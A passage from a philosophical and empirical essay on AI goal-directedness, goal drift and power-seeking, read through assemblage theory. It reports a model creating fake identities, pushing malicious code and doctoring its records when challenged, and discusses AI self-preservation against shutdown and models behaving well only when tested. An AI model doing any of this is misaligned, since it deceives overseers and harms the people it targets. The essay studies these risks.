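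The number measures evidence, so it grows with the number of decisions. If the mouse chooses the cheese nine times in ten, that record is about 40 times as likely if it has the goal as if it is guessing. Oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because the unsigned version counts consistent avoidance as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. If a system could reach a certain goal only by controlling a power station, an observer who watched it take the power station could not tell from that alone whether it had a further goal, though this matters less if the worry is the takeover itself.

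Two of the limits that MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge matter more here. The score depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure, so a low score may only mean that she measured the wrong ones. It also covers only the situations in which she observed the system. Two goals that lead to the same actions in the laboratory will get the same score there, even if they would lead to very different actions elsewhere. So the score alone can't show that a system would keep its goal in a new setting, which the strong version of the risk argument assumes.

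Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They say we can always describe a goal more finely, and nothing in the behaviour tells us where to stop. A mouse going after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and if it wanted cheese only with olives, it is unclear whether cheese would still be its goal. Their other main objection is that when two mice are after one piece of cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They suggest modelling goal-directedness as something that emerges among several interacting agents, not as an inner cause of what each one does.

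The problem of company is serious for anyone applying these formulas to a team of AI agents, but the problem of fineness is less serious. An experimenter can swap the cheddar for brie and see what the mouse does. If no possible change would separate two descriptions of the goal, it hardly matters which one she uses. The choice matters even less for the risk argument, whose point is that many different goals call for the same means. Rajcic and Søgaard do show that a score is always a property of a system, a list of outcomes and a range of situations taken together, so an engineer who reports only the score leaves out most of the information.

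### Which part of an AI agent would have the goal?

With an AI agent, at least four things could count as the "one system" in the argument, whereas a researcher measuring a mouse already knows what counts as the mouse.

- The weights are the numbers that training fixed, and they are identical in every copy of a model.
- A running copy is the model at work on one task, together with the transcript of what it has done so far.
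- A persona is the character a model presents, such as a helpful assistant. One set of weights can produce several, and the same persona can appear in thousands of running copies.
- The whole scaffolded system includes the instructions, the tools, the stored memory and any other copies working on the task.

Which part of a system counts as the agent affects what instrumental convergence predicts. Omohundro's robot protects itself, but ending one running copy of a present system leaves the weights untouched, and a company can replace the weights while keeping the instructions and the memory. If the goal is in the instructions, a system trying to ensure the goal is pursued might do best to protect the instructions and let its weights be replaced. If the goal is in the weights, the system would have reason to avoid retraining but little reason to keep a conversation from ending. People who say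 that an AI will "preserve itself" usually don't specify whether they mean the running copy, the weights, the instructions or the memory.

### Goals that somebody put in the prompt

Most of the experiments give a model a written goal and observe what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make full use of their abilities. It placed eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-only world of toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent, so a careful builder would measure several times.

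They first tested each model on the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then used the results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. The score is the model's improvement over random choice, divided by the improvement that full use of its abilities would bring. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities would give 16 and the model managed 15.5, it would score 0.5. A model with weak abilities would score 1 if it used them fully. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this separates how fully a model uses its abilities from how well it performs.

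Across 30 runs of each task with three, four and five blocks, most models fell short of full effort, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to it. Every model measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

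Each run tests one running copy of a model, with almost no scaffold, on a goal that lasts at most about a hundred steps. But the results also bear on the weights, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and again when Everitt and colleagues knocked down a half-built tower to see which models would start over. This suggests that the tendency to pursue a given goal belongs to the model, even though the prompt's writer supplies the goal.

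*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests how long models keep to a goal they are given. Four models acted as portfolio managers at an imaginary firm. In each run, the model was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news reports and emails from unhappy stakeholders that favoured the other goal, but never an order to change. The drift score is the drop, compared with an undisturbed run, in the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal. If that share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, drift would be 0.2.

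Scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the profit goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Adding that profit was the manager's "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply in every model. In the hardest test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means, and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed almost perfectly, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks they already held than to buy new ones.

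Arike and colleagues were looking for intrinsification, in which a system goes on pursuing a means, such as money, after the means has stopped serving its end. This would be one way for a machine to become power-seeking. Their results look more like habit. When they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they filled the transcript with examples of the agent answering in gibberish, the models that were prone to drift tended to carry on in gibberish. Many of the individual correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues treat the link as only suggestive.

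*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, provides the best evidence on where a goal is located. Menon and colleagues ran newer models in the same simulation, with more explicit instructions. Under pressure alone, every model except the older GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for all 30 steps. They then had GPT-4o mini run the fund badly for 30 steps and gave its transcript to another model to continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the drift. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

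In another experiment, the same model ran throughout, but after 15 steps the researchers rewrote its original instructions to change the goal from maximising profit to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit. These two models still had the record of their earlier trades, and they were also getting new messages in favour of profit, because the researchers always applied pressure against the current goal. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the trading record from that of the messages.

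A goal can pass from one set of weights to another through a transcript, and for some models a transcript can outweigh the instructions, at least when outside pressure reinforces it. On this evidence, a prompted goal belongs much more plausibly to the running copy, including its transcript, than to the weights. But the weights determine how much influence the transcript has, since GPT-5.1 received the same one and did not adopt the goal. Menon and colleagues used only ten runs per condition, and in a second simulation, where the agent ranked patients in an emergency room, the effect of an inherited transcript depended heavily on the setting.

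The improvement between the two studies is awkward because customers want a manager that can't be talked out of its goal, and the third step of the risk argument depends on the same trait. Menon and colleagues note that agents which resist drift may also be harder to correct.

### Do the failures point the same way?

If a system is pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should have a pattern. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out in a blog post that the usual fears about AI assume it will be "supercoherent", whereas humans, the most intelligent creatures we know of, are "a hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour. He later tested the idea with researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question at least 30 times and split their error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the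 next, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Two archers each miss the centre of the target by three centimetres on every shot. One always hits to the right, as if she were aiming at a different point, so all of her error is bias and her error-incoherence is 0. The other hits to the right half the time and to the left half the time. His arrows average out to the centre, so he doesn't seem to be aiming elsewhere. All of his error is variance, and his error-incoherence is 1.

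Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors were equally or less consistent on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they learned the correct target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

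RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this technical sense of "incoherent" has little to do with the ordinary one. Suppose a third archer hits the exact centre 99 times in 100 and once lands three centimetres to the right. Her error-incoherence is 0.99 because almost all of her error is variance, yet in any ordinary sense she is the most coherent of the three. The measure describes only failures, so a system that nearly always achieved its goal could still score as almost completely incoherent. In the comments, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

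According to *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, the main experiment doesn't settle the conclusion either. One problem is that models reason for longer on harder questions, and anyone's answers to hard questions vary more. To account for this, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much less consistent, though they were correct about as often. This addresses the concern about question difficulty, but an attempt might also run long because it had already gone wrong.

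It also matters whether the system being tested is the weights or a single running copy. Thirty attempts at a question are thirty running copies of the same weights. If the copies fail in thirty different ways, the weights probably don't contain one wrong goal that shows up on every attempt, but each copy could still have stuck to a single plan from beginning to end. High error-incoherence is therefore compatible with two different outcomes for a company that runs a thousand copies. It might get a thousand unrelated accidents, or it might get 999 good results and one copy that pursued a bad plan with great persistence.

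Hägele and colleagues also concede that, in their tasks, the goal the models trained on was more or less the goal people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will get better at the wrong thing. The OpenAI training run that reinforced cheating may be an example.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

All of these experiments leave out goals that a model might have acquired in training. Everitt and colleagues and Arike and colleagues both say that they studied only goals given in the prompt. A prompted goal ends with the task, and whoever writes the next prompt can have the same model, with the same weights, cut emissions instead of maximising profit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality, the range of domains in which an agent can work, as one of the four dimensions on which agents differ, and they describe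 AI agents as able to pursue a wide range of goals. Pursuing many goals is nearly the opposite of keeping one goal across many domains, but people who worry about "general" AI can easily confuse the two.

A goal that stayed with a model from task to task would have to be in the weights, or in a persona that the weights reliably produce. There is some evidence that training can put dispositions there. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, cites work in which researchers trained models to make risky decisions and then found that the models could describe themselves as risk-taking, although the training examples never described them that way. A taste for risk isn't a goal, but this one came from training rather than from a prompt. None of the experiments described so far tests a persona directly. A researcher could do so by giving one model several characters and the same task,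 and checking whether any unprompted aim appeared in all of them.

Ward would ascribe agency to a system to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He says chess programs adapt well but only to chess, while language models work almost anywhere but can change what they do because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt. He also doubts that a more sophisticated system would keep its goals fixed. People sometimes think about what they want and decide to want something else, and an AI that could reflect on itself might do the same. Omohundro and Bostrom would answer that a system has a reason to protect its present goals, since a future self with other goals won't serve them. This is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's calculations support. But the answer assumes that the system judges its future by its present goals, which a person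 reconsidering what she wants isn't doing. Ward knew of no test of any AI system's ability to reflect on its goals in this way.

The newest evidence comes from behavior that the experimenters did not set out to study. Fourie recounts a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about how Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model, behaved during a test of its hacking skills. To reach its assigned goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which seems right, since we can't infer from a single case how often a model would do the same or in what circumstances.

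Still, it fits the first three steps of the argument quite closely. A running copy had one goal, worked out that deceiving people would help, and took steps to avoid being stopped. The goal came from the testers, and there is no sign that it outlasted the test. The models in the trading and block-building experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and they were already getting better at keeping a goal through a single long task. But to find out whether any set of weights carries a goal of its own from one task to the next, someone would have to follow the same weights through many unrelated jobs, with different instructions in each, and look for a result that kept turning up though nobody had asked for it.

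## Can a theory of assemblages describe one system that keeps its goal across settings?

Suppose a researcher followed one set of weights through hundreds of unrelated jobs and found that in every job the model tried to get more computing power than it needed. A company thinking of using the model would care mainly about what this record suggested for the next job, such as what the model would do with a larger budget or when nobody was watching. These are questions about dispositions, meaning what a thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

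Most arguments about AI risk concern dispositions, and some theories of distributed agency have no room for them. The objection has four steps:

1. To fear a system because it keeps its goal across settings is to make a claim about what it would do in settings it has not met.
2. According to a strictly relational theory, an actor is only what it does in its actual relations with other things.
3. What a system would do in a setting it has not met is not part of any actual relation.
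4. So someone who holds a strictly relational theory can describe such a system only after it has acted.

A relational theorist will probably resist at the third step. Two models could have identical records in every test even though engineers had rewarded one of them in training for slipping a flaw into any program it wrote for a hospital, because no test mentioned a hospital. The theorist can reply that the models have different training histories and different weights, and that both differences are actual. But any two models differ in billions of weights, most of which have nothing to do with hospitals. Picking out the ones that matter requires asking what the model would do if a hospital came up, which is a question about a disposition.

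The objection is about whether the system already has a disposition before the hospital places its order, not whether that disposition would be easy to discover. An engineer who believes in dispositions has the same test results as everyone else and may guess wrong about how the system will behave in the next setting.

### Harman's surplus

Graham Harman, whose object-oriented ontology Mitew borrowed for his account of Truth Terminal, has developed this criticism most fully. Harman's *Prince of Networks* (2009) praises Latour for treating every link between two things, whether people or acid and seashells, as an achievement that needs explaining. But Harman objects that Latour leaves "no gap at all between a thing's inherent reality and its effects". Latour defines an actor by its current alliances and denies that an actor contains its future states in potential form.

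Harman argues that something like a microbe either was or wasn't at work in 1700, long before Pasteur. Latour holds that Pasteur's laboratory produced the microbe retroactively. Harman thinks this gives too much weight to the moment when people became aware of the microbe, which had been affecting dogs, milk and wine all along. Latour could accept much of this, because he allows nonhuman things to act on one another, and the souring of milk in 1700 was already an effect. A disposition is a harder case for him, since it may not have affected anything yet. For example, cotton in a warehouse is flammable even if it never burns, and an insurer will charge more to cover it than to cover bricks.

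In a later book, *Immaterialism*, Harman connects the point to change. He thinks an object must be "more than its components" and also "less than its current actions" (quoted in Carrigan, 2017, *The Surplus of Objects*), because otherwise we cannot conceive of it doing anything other than what it is doing now.

Harman makes a similar charge against Barad in *Agential and Speculative Realism*, where he distinguishes two ways of explaining a thing away. Someone who "undermines" a table says it is only particles, or a passing shape in some deeper flow, while someone who "overmines" it says it is nothing beyond its effects and appearances. He thinks Barad does both. On his reading, Barad reduces things to the phenomena they take part in, which leaves them no "unexpressed reservoir" from which anything new could come, and then explains change by the dynamism of the whole. Harman compares this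 to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Harman combines two claims that need separate answers. The first is that a world made entirely of relations could never change, which seems wrong. A planet's position and velocity relative to the sun are relations, and the planet moves without drawing on any hidden reserve. His second claim, that strict relationism leaves no facts about what a thing would do, is much more convincing. The law an astronomer uses to calculate next year's orbit also implies where the planet would go if a passing star disturbed it, and strict relationism leaves out facts of that kind.

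The joke about opium also applies to Harman's claim that phenomena, as Barad conceives them, lack the "hidden volcanic energy" that could turn them into something different. This energy explains no more than opium's sleep-inducing power does, and no test could reveal it, so it can't help a company that wants to know how its model will treat a hospital.

Another relational argument is that a thing's properties change with its surroundings. The essay *Networks*, which traces the reception of actor-network theory in Britain, gives the example of a drug molecule that behaves differently in pure form, in solution, in a tablet and in a patient's body, so "You can't say that the molecule has given properties." But sugar dissolves in tea and not in olive oil, and nobody concludes that it has no fixed disposition to dissolve. A disposition covers how a thing behaves in each setting, so the behavior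 can differ a great deal between settings while the disposition stays the same.

This matters for AI because a constant goal can produce inconsistent behaviour. A model whose goal was to be released would have reason to behave well in the laboratory and might behave badly afterwards. Barad's account would treat the tested model and the released model as belonging to two different phenomena, each with its own apparatus, just as light is a wave in one set-up and a particle in another. That is a good warning against assuming that laboratory results will carry over. But it leaves no way to say that one model with one goal produced both kinds of behaviour, which is the possibility an evaluator most needs to consider.

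### When nobody steers

Bennett's claim that no member can consistently determine what an assemblage does is also hard to apply to an AI system that reliably directed its users, its tools and thousands of copies of itself towards one result. If the claim is part of the definition of an assemblage, this grouping wouldn't be one, and her theory wouldn't cover the case people fear most. If the claim is a generalisation about how groupings behave, it may be false of some of them. The behaviour of the power grid once the blackout's cascade was under way supports the generalisation, but the behaviour of a well-drilled army under its commander doesn't.

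A group without a leader can still have a goal. If someone blocks an ant trail, the ants usually find another way to the food, so the colony as a whole pursues the same goal by different means, though no ant has a plan of the route. Bennett could say that some assemblages also pursue goals in this way, but the only direction she gives them is a trajectory, which has no endpoint that they could fail to reach.

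Bennett's preface contains a more promising idea, that things can act with "trajectories, propensities, or tendencies of their own". In the next paragraph, however, she adopts Latour's rule that we deduce an actant's competence from its performance. A thing can have a propensity before it has performed at all, whereas under Latour's rule no one may attribute competence to it until it has performed. If Bennett took propensities seriously, she could accept that the two models in the hospital example differ, but she would have to follow Latour less closely.

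### How many things come to act as one

To describe the system that worries people, a theory needs a unit, a way for that unit to persist across settings, and a goal. Actor-network theorists have thought hard about the unit. In *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (1981), Callon and Latour refuse to assume at the outset that some actors are large and others small. According to *Networks*, they were objecting to sociologists who use a different framework for big actors than for small ones. In their account, a macro-actor, such as a state or a large firm, is an ordinary actor that has got many others to act as one and can speak for them.

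Their example is a French plan for electric cars. In the 1970s engineers at the national electricity company, EDF, foresaw a future without petrol engines in which Renault would only build the car bodies. For a while EDF spoke for the batteries, for future motorists and even for Renault. Then Renault's engineers questioned whether the batteries would work and whether motorists wanted such a car, and EDF's plan failed.

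A macro-actor is a unit, and it persists as long as its members keep to their roles. An AI agent that hired people, borrowed accounts and started copies of itself, all for one project, would fit the description well. But EDF's engineers had their plan before they enlisted anybody. Callon and Latour assume that somebody already has a goal and explain how it gains support.

Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, gives a fuller account of how the unit holds together. He uses the word "punctualisation" for a network that counts as a single actor. One of his examples is a television, which is a single simple object to most people most of the time, but becomes a collection of components when it breaks down and someone has to repair it. Another is the bank BCCI, which was a place to deposit money for a small businessman but became a tangle of criminal transactions for the fraud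 investigators. Law says this unity is precarious because the parts may at any time "make off on their own".

His examples don't distinguish looking like one thing from acting as one thing. BCCI looked simple to its customers whatever was going on inside, but a healthy body keeps its temperature steady whether or not anyone thinks of it as a unit. Only acting as one thing matters here, since a thousand AI agents that work together are no less dangerous if their users see a thousand separate assistants. If punctualisation is restricted to that kind of unity, it provides a unit and a fragile kind of persistence.

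Law also applies the idea to himself. He writes that without his computer, colleagues, books and desk, he wouldn't be a sociologist producing papers but "something quite other". Likewise, an AI agent isn't much of an agent without its scaffold, tools and memory. But if Law got a new desk and computer, he would presumably start writing sociology again, while his neighbour, given the same equipment, would not. Some of what makes Law a sociologist therefore stays with him when his equipment changes.

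He comes closest to describing a goal when he discusses strategy. He says an actor holds a network together better if it can anticipate how the members will respond. Historians have linked this ability to printing, double-entry bookkeeping and other ways of bringing information about distant things to one place, which Latour calls a centre of translation. Explicit calculation is possible only where such a centre exists. This is a sensible account of what planning requires, and it suggests that an AI agent's shared notes and stored records are part of what enables it to plan, but it leaves out what the plan is for. Latour (1999) warns against imagining the network as a "Big Animal" that stands behind local events, and directs attention to the small, particular places where someone or something sums up many interactions.

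### Weights as immutable mobiles

Latour's "immutable mobile" is a thing that keeps its form as it travels. In his favourite example, the French navigator La Pérouse landed on the island of Sakhalin in 1787 and wanted to know about the coast. A local man drew him a map in the sand. The tide was rising, so another man copied the map into a notebook, which could travel to Versailles. Law's list of immutable mobiles includes letters of credit, military orders and cannon balls.

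Copied model weights are an extreme case of immutable mobiles. Two copies of a weights file on different continents agree in every digit, while a notebook can be damaged. This gives the risk arguments the persistence they need, but sociologists who look only for links between actors are unlikely to notice it. A thousand running copies may respond to the same situation in the same way because they have the same disposition, without exchanging any messages.

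The unit is less clear, because the file can be counted as one thing or as a thousand, and the idea doesn't include a goal. A military order carries a general's goal to a distant regiment, whereas the same weights can be used to cut carbon emissions under one prompt and maximise profit under another. Law also cautions that a material's durability depends on its relations, since walls hold prisoners "only while there are also prison guards". Weights likewise do nothing without processors and electricity, and their behaviour varies with the instructions and software around them, as it did when OpenAI reran its hacking test. The weights can therefore stay fixed while their effects vary, as one would expect if they carry different responses to different settings rather than one fixed way of behaving.

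### DeLanda's knife and Spinoza's striving

Manuel DeLanda takes the word "assemblage" from Deleuze and Guattari, as Bennett does, but rejects the strict relationism that causes the problem. Harman calls DeLanda a leading realist in continental philosophy, meaning someone who thinks the world exists independently of our minds. In *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006) and later books, DeLanda treats each assemblage, whether a person, a firm or a city, as an individual with its own history. Its parts also exist independently, so a part can leave one assemblage and join another.

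DeLanda distinguishes a thing's properties from its capacities and tendencies. A knife's sharpness is a property, which it has at every moment. Its capacity to cut can be exercised only on something else, such as bread, but DeLanda says the capacity is real even if the knife stays in a drawer and never cuts anything. The knife's steel also has a tendency to melt if it gets hot enough, whether or not it ever does. This distinction answers the second step of the objection, because an assemblage can do much more than it actually does. It also improves on Harman's account, since anyone can find out about a knife's capacity to cut by trying it on a loaf.

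An assemblage of this kind is a unit and can persist while its parts come and go, as a firm does when its staff change. DeLanda also counts bureaucracies with a strict chain of command as assemblages, so his theory, unlike Bennett's, easily accommodates a member that directs the others.

DeLanda's theory still doesn't account for goals. A marble released anywhere in a bowl tends to roll to the bottom, but if a lump of clay blocks its way, it stops. The theory also needs a capacity to select actions for their likely results. Kenton and colleagues test for this capacity by asking whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. DeLanda has no reason to reject adding it, since he already accepts that some assemblages have capacities that others lack.

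Spinoza's conatus, the striving of every body to continue in existence, differs from the goal of Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off so that it can win. If a better player would take over the game once the robot shut down, the robot should accept being shut down. One of Spinoza's bodies could not sacrifice itself for chess, because he held that nothing destroys itself and that only outside causes can destroy it. An experimenter could test which description fits an AI agent by telling it that a more capable copy will finish its job and then seeing whether it accepts being shut down.

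Bennett's claim that conative bodies form alliances to increase their power also resembles the prediction that an AI system will collect resources. But the reasons differ, because Spinoza thought that striving comes first and that we call things good because we strive for them. Conatus therefore describes a unit that persists and whose only aim is to keep persisting. It includes no further goal that would explain why a system protects itself in one case and gives itself up in another.

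### Ten thousand agents and a problem about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer checked the proof.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. They set an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open and on a few easier ones. The agents worked in groups and could message others in the same group. Some groups were asked to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others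 to prove that they can break down.

Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, and surprised the staff by solving that problem. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents there from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, it replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to gather the best ideas from each group and turn them into new prompts. A group of roughly 10,000 agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

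If we describe the run as an assemblage, it includes the agents, the proof-checking software, a saved copy of the internet, the staff, a rumour, a great deal of money, the Clay Institute's wording of the problem and earlier mathematicians. We would then expect the connections to matter as much as the members. Cutting off the messages, or leaving out the pooling by Codex, should do more damage than losing the same share of agents. We would also expect turning points that nobody planned, such as the Euler solution, which redirected the whole effort. Latour says to look for the small places where somebody adds things up, so we would pay special attention to Codex.

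If the run is described as one system with a goal, it should keep pursuing that goal when conditions change. If one approach fails, the effort should move to another. If somebody replaces the model, the new model should continue with the same problem, and work should stop when the system reaches whatever counts as success. The first description gives no reason to expect any of this. The run did continue after the change of model, and every reassignment of agents that OpenAI reports moved them towards Navier–Stokes.

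It also stopped where this description implies it should. According to Scientific American, the official problem allows an outside force, although many experts had in mind a fluid without one. The prompts included the official versions, so a proof that used such a force was enough.

Only the whole operation, including OpenAI's staff, kept the same goal throughout, and that goal was broader than solving Navier–Stokes. The staff wanted to test the new model on famous problems, and they concentrated on this one when it began to look the most likely to be solved. The goal can't have belonged to the weights alone, because OpenAI replaced them, or to each agent, because staff moved agents from one problem to another. The group of 10,000 agents pursued Navier–Stokes for longer, but people and Codex kept revising its prompts.

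Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working "largely autonomously". That may be right about the mathematics, but OpenAI's staff chose the problem, divided the agents into groups and decided to redirect them. It is therefore correct to call the run goal-directed, but this provides little support for the fear of a machine that carries its own goal from one setting to the next.

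Staff could also test for such a goal by giving the agents a different problem halfway through and leaving their old notes in place. If the agents dropped Navier–Stokes, the goal would have come from their instructions. If they kept returning to it, the goal would lie somewhere in the notes, the group or the weights. OpenAI did something similar when it moved agents off the other Millennium problems, but it doesn't say whether it gave running agents new instructions or started new agents. It reports no agent that refused to move. Another test would be to let a group recruit agents from other groups. A group that was selecting actions to get the proof would probably recruit as many as were useful. In the actual run, people allocated the computing power.

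On 3 September, before OpenAI had announced anything, the mathematician Terence Tao outlined a very similar scenario in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (Tao, 2026). A company points an autonomous system with enormous computing power at Navier–Stokes and keeps the process private. The problem is solved, but mathematics gains almost nothing. Unlike that company, OpenAI published the proof and an outline of its method. Tao based his scenario on what such systems can do and what a company might want from them. Nobody could have reached it by tracing the network's connections, because the public didn't yet know the network existed.

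The assemblage description does better with the dispute over credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, making heavy use of AI models, including OpenAI's Codex. Building on ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, they had proved that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It adds that de-identified data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

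The announcement credited a single author, "an internal OpenAI system", but within a day people were arguing about its training data, its prompts and the mathematicians whose ideas it may have absorbed. This reversed the punctualisation, as when Law's television breaks down and its parts become visible. An assemblage theorist would have expected to find all these contributors, which somebody who thinks only about the system's goal would have had no reason to look for.

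Even so, a longer list of contributors doesn't answer Buckmaster's question, which is whether the model would have found the proof without those sessions. OpenAI would have to train a model without the data and run the search again to find out. An actor-network theorist has particular trouble with this counterfactual, because data stripped of its origin leaves few traces to follow. Knowing the system's goal doesn't help either, since a system can pursue a proof equally well with borrowed ideas.

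### Which versions pass

Latour's theory fails the test if we take literally his claim that an actor is nothing beyond its present alliances. His method of studying actors through trials fares better, since researchers can run copies of a model through invented emergencies and carefully record the results. But nobody would run these trials without believing that the model already had some disposition for them to reveal, so Latour's followers can keep the method only by giving up his strict claim about actors.

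Barad's theory also fails, and it is harder to repair. Barad could say that certain patterns reliably recur from one apparatus to the next, and such patterns would serve some of the purposes of a disposition. But to say that one system keeps its goal, Barad would have to allow that something stays the same when the apparatus changes, and the theory's main purpose is to deny that separate things do this.

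Bennett's theory could describe a system that keeps its goal across settings if she made three changes. She would have to treat the propensities in her preface as real before anything has acted, and either drop the claim that no member can consistently steer a group or present it as a generalisation with exceptions. She would also have to distinguish goals from trajectories, which would weaken the equality among things that she cares about. Law's theory needs less change. He already has a unit and explains why it is fragile and what planning depends on. He would have to accept that some networks really act as one, however they look, and that there are facts about what they would do if circumstances changed.

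DeLanda's theory can treat "one system that keeps its goal across settings" as a possible kind of assemblage if we add only the capacity to choose actions for their results. The system could be a single running copy of a model or a group of 10,000 agents, with or without the staff who direct them. An engineer can find out which by replacing one part at a time and checking whether the goal remains.

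## What happens to power-seeking when it is redefined in new materialist terms?

DeLanda's theory could describe the kind of system feared in AI risk arguments if the theory included a capacity to choose actions for their results. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the sociology journal *Thesis Eleven*, instead keeps the phrase "power-seeking" but drops the requirement that the system plans. It aims to detach the phrase from "apocalyptic discourses about AI's future risks to humanity". Latour had listed things that nonhuman actors may do, such as "authorize, allow, afford, encourage", and the article adds seeking.

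The article defines power-seeking as the propensity of any nonhuman actor to extend its program of action (what it tends to do or get done) to gain ability or control. A chatbot that draws in more users, data and computing power seeks power in this sense, whether or not it wants anything. The article also attacks the existing idea of power-seeking. It treats the theory behind that idea as a story about the end of the world, and the best-known experiment as mere text prediction.

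### Myths, funders and premises

The article reads Bostrom and Carlsmith as apocalyptic narrative, and the resemblance is real, since in both, people create something more powerful than themselves and may lose control of it for good. Tracing an argument to a myth may explain why it grips people, but its premises could still be true. They have to be checked, just as a town that gets a flood warning has to check the river level even though people have told flood stories since long before anyone measured rivers.

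Who made an argument, and who paid for it, matters more when readers have to take someone's word. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith gives a 65 per cent chance that the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070. This is a personal judgement, which he says comes partly from investigations by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has put significant resources into AI risk. Readers who can't retrace those investigations have some reason to discount the number. But they can work out for themselves whether computing power would help with most goals, so it matters less who funded that argument.

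Carlsmith also treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because its objectives are flawed, sends power only to town A during certain storms. The AI might plan cleverly for town A without considering hacking into more computers or resisting the engineers who try to remove it. He writes that it would be great news for safety if such systems proved easy to train.

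Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the argument on its merits. He points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would already count as misaligned, so showing that some misalignment is likely proves little. The argument works only if systems care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighs that concern. He doubts that language models will be like that, because they understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

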